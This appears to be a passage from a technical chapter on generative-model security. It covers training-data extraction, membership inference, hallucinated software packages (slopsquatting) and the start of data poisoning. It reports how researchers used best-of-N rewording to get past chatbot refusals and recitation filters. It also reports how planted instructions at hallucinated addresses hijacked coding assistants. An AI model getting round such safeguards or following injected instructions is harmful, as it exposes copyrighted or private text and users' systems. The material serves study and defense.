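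If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the chance that a continuation is an exact copy is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. By the repeated-sampling formula, an attacker who draws 135 continuations then has an even chance of getting at least one exact copy. If each token has a probability of 0.5, which is still high for ordinary prose, the chance that a continuation is an exact copy falls to about one in a quadrillion. Long exact copies therefore almost never come from text that is merely predictable. Longer memorized passages also take more samples to extract. With 100 tokens at 0.9 each, the attacker needs about 26,000 samples for an even chance.

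A tester who has the weights can calculate this probability directly, as Jones and colleagues did for harmful texts.

### The first extraction attacks

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 that were suspiciously probable. They found that 604 of these contained text from the training data, in some cases including people's names and phone numbers. Some of the text appeared in only one training document.

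Two years later, Carlini and others turned to diffusion models. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and used a program to search for near-copies. The program found 94, or about one for every 3,700 captions, even though the team had chosen the pictures most likely to leak.

Also in 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT emit training text unrelated to the prompt. The ordinary prefix test works badly on chatbots because they tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. The attack showed that chat training had made memorized text harder to reach but had not removed it.

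The low rates in such studies encouraged technology companies to describe memorization in court as a rare bug. Later work on books shows why a low rate can be misleading.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers drew half of the sample at random and picked the rest by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

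They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second half (the suffix) given the first. They counted a suffix as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

Coverage by Llama 3.1 70B was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books but about 96 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage of that book was still 43 percent when the researchers required a probability of at least 50 percent, which means an attacker would need at most two tries on average. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the same model's coverage stayed below 0.4 percent at all reported thresholds.

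How much of a book can be recovered depends on the model as well as the book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 and 6 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other developers. Among Llama models in the same size class, newer ones typically memorized more of particular books than older ones. Longer prefixes can also increase coverage. For *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token ones.

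These probabilities describe short pieces, and an attacker who needs half of a book as prompts to get the other half has gained little. But the researchers also extracted a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They gave the model the book's first few words and let it continue from its own output, using a search that keeps several likely continuations at each step. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, inserted where the model tended to stop.

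### Averages and targets

On random passages from Books3, the same model's extraction rate was only about 0.6 percent. Llama 3.1 70B is much closer to having memorized one book in 170 completely and nothing of the others than to having memorized 0.6 percent of every book, though either would produce that average.

The average helps a developer estimate how often ordinary users will see copied text, provided those users make ordinary requests. It is less useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who chooses a text that is likely to come out, or for a person whose medical notes are in the training data, who cares only about those notes. The same problem arose with averages over prompts that had unequal failure rates.

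This variation creates problems for both sides in the copyright cases. Cooper and colleagues conclude that some models may count as copies of some books, which hurts the companies. They also conclude that class actions are a poor way to argue this, because one plaintiff's book may be almost entirely memorized and another's hardly at all.

### Copies that are nearly exact

An exact match is too strict a test, because a model may reproduce a page with one comma out of place. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token.

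One passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much an exact test can miss. An early Llama model with 13 billion parameters generates the exact suffix with 14 percent probability. But when the software takes the most probable token at every step, the output is slightly different, so a test that checks only this output finds no extraction. Three likely versions of the passage have a combined probability of 36 percent, and a wider search found a total probability of at least 72 percent for all near-copies.

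Nobody can list all the near-copies, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. The researchers instead search only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. This gives a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Estimating a probability near 0.1 percent reliably by random sampling would take around 100,000 samples.

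Researchers applied four tests to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1 percent | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest, although the model and the text are the same. On Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, all the rates were close to zero.

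### Telling memorization from prediction

When a model's output is a near-copy or a short passage, the resemblance may not come from memorization. If a prompt contains a sentence from a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the output shows only that the chatbot can follow an instruction. A less obvious case involves a published method that counts a quotation as memorized if a program can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. The method succeeds with Llama 2 13B on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also succeeds on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model was trained.

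One proposed remedy for false positives is to also run every extraction test on matched text that the model can't have memorized, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token suffixes from its training data 7.5 percent of the time, and suffixes from newer articles about 1.8 percent of the time. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

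For a single passage, the calculation ranks its score among those of N control passages:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. A tester who calls a passage memorized only when its p-value is 0.5 percent or lower will wrongly flag a comparable unseen passage at most 0.5 percent of the time. This guarantee depends on the controls being comparable to the passage, which nobody can fully verify. It also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 passages should expect some mistakes.

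Attackers of classifiers do something similar when they compare a model's confidence on a record with its scores on records from outside the training set, so in this respect their methods carry over well to generative models.

With calibrated thresholds, a white-box attacker can also identify memorized text that a black-box attacker cannot obtain. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token suffixes from books, the probability thresholds for memorization ranged from 10^(−27) to 10^(−21), depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10^(−20) would count as memorized, but nobody could draw enough samples to see it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling memorized text extractable only if it is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

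### Why membership inference has weakened

If an attacker extracts a text from a model, that text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. A text that can't be extracted may still have been there, since models don't memorize everything they train on. Membership inference is meant to determine whether any given text was in the training data, including text that extraction fails to recover, but it mostly doesn't work well on language models.

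Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a member. Rando and colleagues give the example of a plot summary, which a model could have learned from reviews. Even exact wording is ambiguous, because the training data may lack a passage but contain a copy with different punctuation. Cooper and colleagues treat a sequence as a member if the training data contain anything within a chosen distance of it. This is sensible, but a true non-member must then have no near-copy anywhere in a training set that may run to trillions of tokens. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models.

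A control experiment in the 2025 book study illustrates the problem. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it gave high probabilities to four short passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were widely copied quotations, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. Cooper and colleagues reasonably conclude that Phi 4 had memorized the quotations from other sources. A cruder test would have indicated that the book was in Phi 4's training data.

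Duan and colleagues tried several membership attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). The training data were public, so the researchers could check the answers. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between text inside and outside the training set, and to making few passes over a huge dataset. A classifier may train on each record dozens of times, which leaves a much stronger trace.

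Membership inference has to work on typical documents, while extraction only has to find exceptional ones. Suppose the average log probability per token is −2.50 for members and −2.52 for non-members, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across documents in each group. A randomly chosen member then scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member only 51 percent of the time. But a suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 averages about −0.1, almost five standard deviations above the typical member.

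Some apparent successes in detecting whether a text was in a model's training data came from faulty tests. Testers often took members (texts in the training data) from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the two groups differed in the dates and events they mentioned. In 2024, Das and colleagues showed that simple programs that never query the model could separate the groups in several published test sets better than the attacks under study. Hayes and colleagues later ran cleaner tests with a stronger attack, which involves training many comparison models. The attack worked, but with limited success, and few attackers could afford to use it on a large commercial model.

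More passages can be extracted from larger models. In the near-copy experiments, 240 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* were extractable from the smallest Llama 2 model and 4,324 from the largest, which has ten times as many parameters. As models and their training sets grow, an attacker learns less about whether an average document was in the data but can recover more text outright. Those who see attacks on generative models as a new problem expected leaks to become larger and harder to define, and the evidence supports both predictions.

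### Books from commercial models

Outsiders don't know exactly what commercial models were trained on, so anyone who claims to have extracted a book from one is also claiming that the text was in its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025 and claimed extraction only for nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

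The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the continuation was close enough, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book. Two models complied with the first request as it stood. For the other two, the researchers used the best-of-N attack, altering the wording of the request until one version worked. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

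| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

By comparison, the longest string that Nasr and colleagues had extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or several hundred words.

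Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the models by how much they memorize. They chose different settings for each model to recover as much as possible, and each row reports a single run. GPT-4.1's figure is low largely because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at every chapter and retried refused requests, which sometimes succeeded later.

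*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Most runs on the eleven books under copyright recovered 10 percent of the text or less. The researchers got nearly complete copies of four books, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of which were in the public domain.

The control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening closely enough to pass the first step, which supports the method. However, an older book in the sample, *The Duchess War*, also failed this step with every model, so failure doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data.

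The companies' safeguards affected how much text the researchers could extract. Refusals ended extraction from GPT-4.1 early, and the researchers had to adjust the length of each reply to avoid triggering other models' protections. That fits the view that the surrounding system matters more than the type of model. But safeguards only control access to text that the weights hold, and two of the four models produced most of a copyrighted book without any jailbreak.

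These models are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by late November 2025. The researchers told the companies about their findings in September 2025. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some systems.

### Fine-tuning that revives memorized books

Chat training makes a model less likely to recite its training data, but fine-tuning can undo this, as it undoes refusals. Researchers had already recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a task that looks harmless, turning plot summaries into prose in a given author's style. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data.

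Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami alone, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, and the longest unbroken passages exceeded 460 words. The fine-tuning data did not contain this text, so it must have come from the original training. Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85 or 90 percent of some books.

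Cooper (2026) disputes this last claim in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepting the long passages but calling the percentages invalid. The percentages count every run of five or more words that matches the book, while the usual minimum for extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Liu and colleagues also pooled 100 answers to each summary, so they searched about 100 times as much text as the book contains. And a summary that supplies the names, events and order of a passage makes short matches likely. Liu and colleagues removed exact overlaps with the summary, but a model can still rebuild a phrase from words scattered through it.

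No experiment on books published after the models' training shows how high the measure would go without memorization. One result suggests that it wouldn't be close to zero. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on machine-written stories, which they interpret as producing very little extraction, its output still covered 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Their other controls compare the books with unrelated books and with text generated for those other books. These controls help rule out chance matches, but not matches that a book's own summary makes likely.

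Cooper objected that Liu and colleagues had not reported how long the matches were. Cooper is a coauthor of the studies of open-weight and commercial models and developed some of the measures that compete with Liu and colleagues' measure, but their own figures support the criticism. In a version of their paper that reports the lengths, 77 percent of the covered words in the tests across authors lay in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent in passages of more than 50. Yet GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words. Extensive recall seems real for a few books, but the typical percentage consists mostly of short matches.

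The best evidence that chat training hides memorized text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released it both before and after that training. For the books tested, coverage reached 92 percent in the original version, which produced passages of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was about 10 to 25 percent in the chat version and rose again to 50 to 80 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami. These levels depend on the five-word measure, and fine-tuning on real novels may also have taught the model to write more like a novel. But the long passages from the original version leave little doubt that the weights held the text throughout.

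The method has limits as an attack. Someone must have the book to write the summaries, and Cooper estimates that generating the answers cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. A person who wants to read the book can buy it for much less. A privacy attacker would have to know roughly what a record says before trying to recover its wording. The finding matters more to developers who let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer who doesn't intend to copy anything might get another author's sentences.

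### Preventing leaks

Removing duplicates from the training data takes fewer resources than any other defense, and it also shortens training. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that if a sequence appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once. The same year, Lee and colleagues reported that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized text about a tenth as often.

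Famous texts are hard to deduplicate because they survive in quotations, reviews and different editions. The seven largest models in the 2025 book study all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Liu and colleagues found that coverage rose with a book's number of ratings on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation may come partly from how they measured coverage, but it fits what the other studies found about popular books. Deduplication therefore lowers the average rate more reliably than it protects the texts an attacker is most likely to choose. It also doesn't help when a model memorizes something from a single document, as GPT-2 did.

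Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether the record was there, however they examine the model. At ε = 1 a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, apart from δ, while at ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000. To achieve this, developers limit how much each record can influence a training step and add random noise to the result. The method works in the same way for classifiers and generative models, and limits both membership inference and extraction.

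The guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly when text is repeated. If a text occurs in ten records, the factor becomes e^(10ε), or about 22,000 at ε = 1, so developers also need to deduplicate the data. They must also decide what counts as a record, because protecting each stretch of 1,000 tokens does little for a person whose address appears in hundreds of documents.

The noise also makes models worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained this way. Google detected no memorization with the prefix test, but rated the model about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. That loss in quality may be acceptable for a small classifier trained on medical records, but developers of leading chatbots have a strong commercial reason to avoid it.

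Filters that block copied output do not affect the model's quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one, which returns an empty reply when it detects recitation. Ahmed and colleagues got fewer empty replies by changing the settings and wording of their requests. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the empty replies included the title of the book, from which an attacker can infer that the blocked text matched it.

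In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped every exact copy of training text, but near-copies still came through. The later figures for *The Great Gatsby* suggest how often this could happen. Counting near-copies added 1,606 extractable sequences to the total for Llama 2 70B. For 80 percent of them, the exact text had a probability of zero under the sampling settings, so an exact-match filter would have had no exact copy to block. A looser filter would catch more near-copies but would also block more legitimate quotation. Both kinds of filter can check output only against a list of texts, which is more practical to compile for published novels than for private email. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, so its training data have only the protection that the developer built in before release.

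## Plausible falsehoods that attackers can use

An attacker can extract training data when a model reproduces its training text too faithfully. Hallucination is the opposite failure, in which a generative model produces a plausible but false statement, often one that nobody wrote. Most hallucinations only mislead the person who asked. They become a security weakness when an attacker can predict which nonexistent resource a model will refer to and create a harmful version of it.

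### Where false statements come from

A model's learned distribution can differ from the world for two reasons. Its training distribution, the mix of texts its developer trained it on, may already differ from the world, or the model may depart from that mix. Training texts contain myths and mistakes, and they go out of date, so a model that matched them perfectly would repeat their errors and have no information about later events. But a model trained only on true sentences can also produce falsehoods, because it gives some probability to combinations it has never seen, as it must to answer new questions. Nearly every point drawn from the mixture in the toy example is new too, but a point makes no claim, so only a new sentence can be false. For example, according to the security company Aikido, a language model merged the names of two real software packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod,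 into "react-codeshift", a package that didn't exist.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how often a model must produce errors even if its training data contain none. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x). They define a classifier that labels x valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and an error otherwise. This classifier needs no training because it only applies a threshold to the model's probabilities.

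In the test for this classifier, half of the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E. The misclassification rate is the share of these texts that the classifier labels wrongly. The result is

generation error ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that a text sampled from the model is in E. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's samples above the threshold and the share of training texts above it.

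The classifier can mistake an error for valid text. Each such error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts 10 percent of E, the model must produce those texts at least 10 percent of the time. The classifier can also reject valid text. If 10 percent of training texts fall below the threshold, then 10 percent of the model's samples do too, give or take δ. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of all the model's samples, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The other samples below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two shares of errors gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because each share covers only half of the test.

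A birthday question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. With a misclassification rate of 0.10 and δ = 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 19 percent. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, |V|/|E| doubles and the bound falls to about 18 percent.

The bound is nearly exact for a model that has no information about a birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are all below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong on the valid half of the test. Its misclassification rate is 0.5 and δ is zero, which makes the bound 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 percent.

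### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues have a related result for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The model may still get the once-mentioned birthdays right, because it may have memorized them, as GPT-2 memorized text from single documents. The argument uses Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is about equal to the share of observations seen exactly once so far. Facts that appear once therefore indicate how many facts are missing from the data, and the model can only guess at the missing ones.

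With N training examples and a share s of them seen only once, the theorem gives, with at least 99 percent probability,

generation error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the bound is about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for a hundred million, so the simple version of the claim holds only for very large datasets.

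### What the bound leaves out

Both results concern base models. Ordinary training to predict text keeps δ small, because if the total probability of the texts above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. The bound allows a model to avoid errors if it is poorly calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and declines all others. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

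They argue that hallucinations survive later training because of how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80 percent confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 if it answers and zero if it abstains.

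Kalai and colleagues provide the best theoretical support for the view that generative models have a new form of the problem classifiers already had. They write that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", and the familiar causes of such errors apply, including missing patterns, a poor model and bad data. But they argue that generating valid text is harder than recognizing it, because a generator has to avoid every error at once, while a classifier judges one text at a time.

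The theorem does not account for an attacker. It limits the total error rate but not which errors occur. If a model spreads its wrong birthdays evenly over 364 dates, someone who bets on one of those dates will match one wrong answer in 364. If nine in ten wrong answers name the same date, a bet on that date will match nine in ten, although the error rate is unchanged. The theorem also treats the world as fixed, but an attacker may be able to create what the model invented.

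### Fewer errors or wider range

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of outputs. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce some valid text.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies this trade-off in a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan devised in 2024. An adversary picks a language (an infinite set of strings) from a collection that the algorithm knows, and reveals its strings one by one. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string that is in the language but that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. In the original game, the algorithm wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes. It can always win if the collection is countable, meaning that the languages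 can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The winner may cover almost none of the language. For example, a player who has to name whole numbers could win by naming only powers of two. Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that makes finitely many mistakes on any countable collection and still covers half of the language, which is the most any algorithm can guarantee. This is compatible with the older results, which concern covering the full range of the language.

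Panigrahi and colleagues let the algorithm make mistakes forever, at a limited rate. For every error rate above zero and every breadth up to one half, they construct an uncountable collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate and breadth. For these collections, no algorithm can lower the error rate by accepting less breadth, or gain breadth by accepting more errors. This has little bearing on real models, since any collection of languages that computer programs can define is countable, and "finitely many" mistakes may still be more than any training run allows for.

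Evidence from software fits the simple trade-off better. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) found that code models that named a wider variety of software packages also tended to invent a larger share of the packages they named.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build on packages that other people publish in public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A command such as "pip install" followed by a package's name downloads and installs the package, which can run any code its publisher included. Almost anyone can publish under an unused name. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name, upload malware and wait for people to follow the model's advice.

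Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term slopsquatting for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The term is modeled on typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of popular packages.

Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement. They took questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and had a language model write more tasks from the descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples in the two languages. The researchers collected the names in install commands, asked each model which packages its code and the original task required, and compared the names with registry lists from January 2024.

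Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7 percent referred to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2 percent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open ones. The true rates may be higher, because an invented name counted as real if someone had already registered it.

An attacker needs invented names that recur. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43 percent of the prompts and never for 39 percent. Some prompts therefore almost always produce the same invented name, and lowering the temperature won't remove it, because it is the model's most probable answer. Only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so the usual checks for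 typosquatting, which look for misspellings, would miss most of them.

Suppose 100,000 people a month ask a model for help with some task, 2 percent of the answers contain the same invented package name, and one in twenty readers of those answers installs the package without checking. An attacker who registers that name once, for free, then gets 100 installations a month.

### Newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the rest. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov extracted names only from install commands and import statements, and because the questions had been public since January 2025 and may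 have been in the models' training data.

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of invented package names were each invented by only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five models he tested invented. By his counts, these are under 5 percent of the distinct invented names but about 42 percent of all the times a model gave an invented name. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models, although some are in namespaces where outsiders can't register names.

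These rates are easy to overstate. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave figures about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import statements as inventions. A program imports the package PyYAML as "yaml", for example. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, including some small open ones. Counting modules that come with the language as inventions would have raised the average to 32.3 percent.

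Other tests show that failure can be rare on average but nearly certain on particular requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for help with named npm packages that don't exist, and 16 of them went along with one such request. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, examples and a security tip. Even the model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives the reader less reason to check.

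Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, directly measured the gap between training data and the world. They gave six models the name of a code project and asked for a command to download it, which requires knowing whose account hosts it. The models named the wrong account in 0.9 percent of queries for five projects from 2013 to 2018, and in 92.4 percent for ten popular projects from 2025. The researchers attribute this to training cutoffs, since models named the right account only for projects older than their cutoff. The answers were also often predictable, and in 26 of the 60 pairings of a recent project with a model, more than half of the replies gave the same address.

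### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown that people and programs use package names that models invent. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, published a harmless package under huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing. Aikido reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

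The name react-codeshift spread without anyone planting it. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that 237 code repositories referred to it, some of them in instructions for AI agents. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could.

Spira and colleagues combined hallucination with indirect prompt injection. They claimed an address that models tended to invent, placed instructions there, and asked six coding assistants to download the real project. In 20 to 65 percent of trials, depending on the assistant and the instructions, the assistants downloaded from the claimed address instead and carried out the instructions. The test was controlled and harmed nobody outside it.

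Evidence of criminal use is weaker. The Czech article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, from Root.cz, reports that the security company Koi linked the package names in PhantomRaven, a malware campaign that came to light in October 2025, to slopsquatting. Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* reported in August 2026 that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under names like those that models invent. The names alone don't prove that hallucinations led any victims to the packages, because a plausible name can also fool someone who never asked a model.

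Churilov tracked 2,282 invented package names and found that within about six months someone had registered 25 of them, or 1.1 percent. At least one of those packages contained malware. He could not tell the motives behind most of the others, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. His list of shared inventions was accidentally public during those six months. The names on it had no more registrations than the rest, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

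In his tests, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Those packages once existed, so the models may have learned the names from old text instead of inventing them.

### Confident errors by classifiers

Classifiers also make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, just as the line in the toy example can confidently misclassify points far from all the data. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs as a cause of errors in both classifiers and generative models. Either kind of model will guess if it has to answer, and it may be highly confident in the guess.

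Someone attacking a malware classifier submits an unfamiliar file and hopes the classifier will label it "harmless". In slopsquatting, the victim asks the model an ordinary question, and the attacker never touches the prompt, the model or its training data. The attacker only needs to register the package name that the model makes up. They couldn't do the same with a label such as "red", because it doesn't refer to anything they could register.

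Classifiers can also make errors that attackers can use. Suppose a voice assistant uses a classifier to match speech to a fixed list of words, and it regularly misclassifies the name of one app as another word. An attacker could publish an app under that word. Such attacks depend on whether outsiders can claim the things that a system's outputs name, and a model that writes free text can name far more of them.

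### Defenses that work

The simplest defense is to check that a package exists before installing it. About 99 percent of the names in Churilov's study were still unregistered at the end of the six months, so a check would have caught nearly all of them. But it fails when an attacker has registered the name, which is the only case that does harm, so Spracklen and colleagues reject it.

Checking that a package exists also lets through real packages that are the wrong ones. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. A user who wants to read tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py". Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore add a classifier that examines a package's name and registry record. Half of the names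 their system flagged already existed, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A list of approved packages is stricter than either method, but someone has to maintain it.

Developers can also make models invent fewer packages. Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods on two open models. Retrieval adds a few relevant real packages to the prompt, self-checking has the model judge whether the packages it named are valid, and fine-tuning trains the model further on answers that contain no invented packages.

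| Method | Invented packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented packages, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning helped most, but it cut DeepSeek's score on a standard programming test from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. Self-checking did little for CodeLlama, which tends to label almost any name as valid. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* also found that retrieval worked best among the methods it compared, cutting the average rate from 24.7 to 11.5 percent, while one method that changes how the model picks tokens raised it to 32.3 percent. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model as it writes and claims to eliminate invented packages, but a monitor that accepts every registered name would also accept one registered by an attacker.

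Looking things up makes a larger difference for agents. In Spira and colleagues' tests, one coding assistant chose the right address for a project 93.4 percent of the time when it searched the web before downloading, compared with 0.9 percent when it didn't. It skipped the search in about a third of cases, depending on the model and the wording of the request. The assistant's developer could require a search every time without changing the model.

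Registries can block the most dangerous names. Reviews by PyPI and the security company Socket found that outsiders could register only 53 of the shared invented names on Churilov's earlier, longer list. An assistant can also ask a person to approve any package new to a project. This helps only if the person checks who published the package and when, because an attacker's package also exists in the registry.

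## Poisoned training data

Poisoning the training data lets an attacker choose which mistake the model makes, instead of registering an invented package name and waiting for the model to make a mistake.

### Moving the line or adding a mark

The simplest way to poison a classifier is to mislabel examples. In the toy example, an attacker could add many points around (1, 0) and label them blue. The line would shift to the right, and the classifier would get some genuine red points wrong. The owner would probably notice, because accuracy on clean test data would fall.

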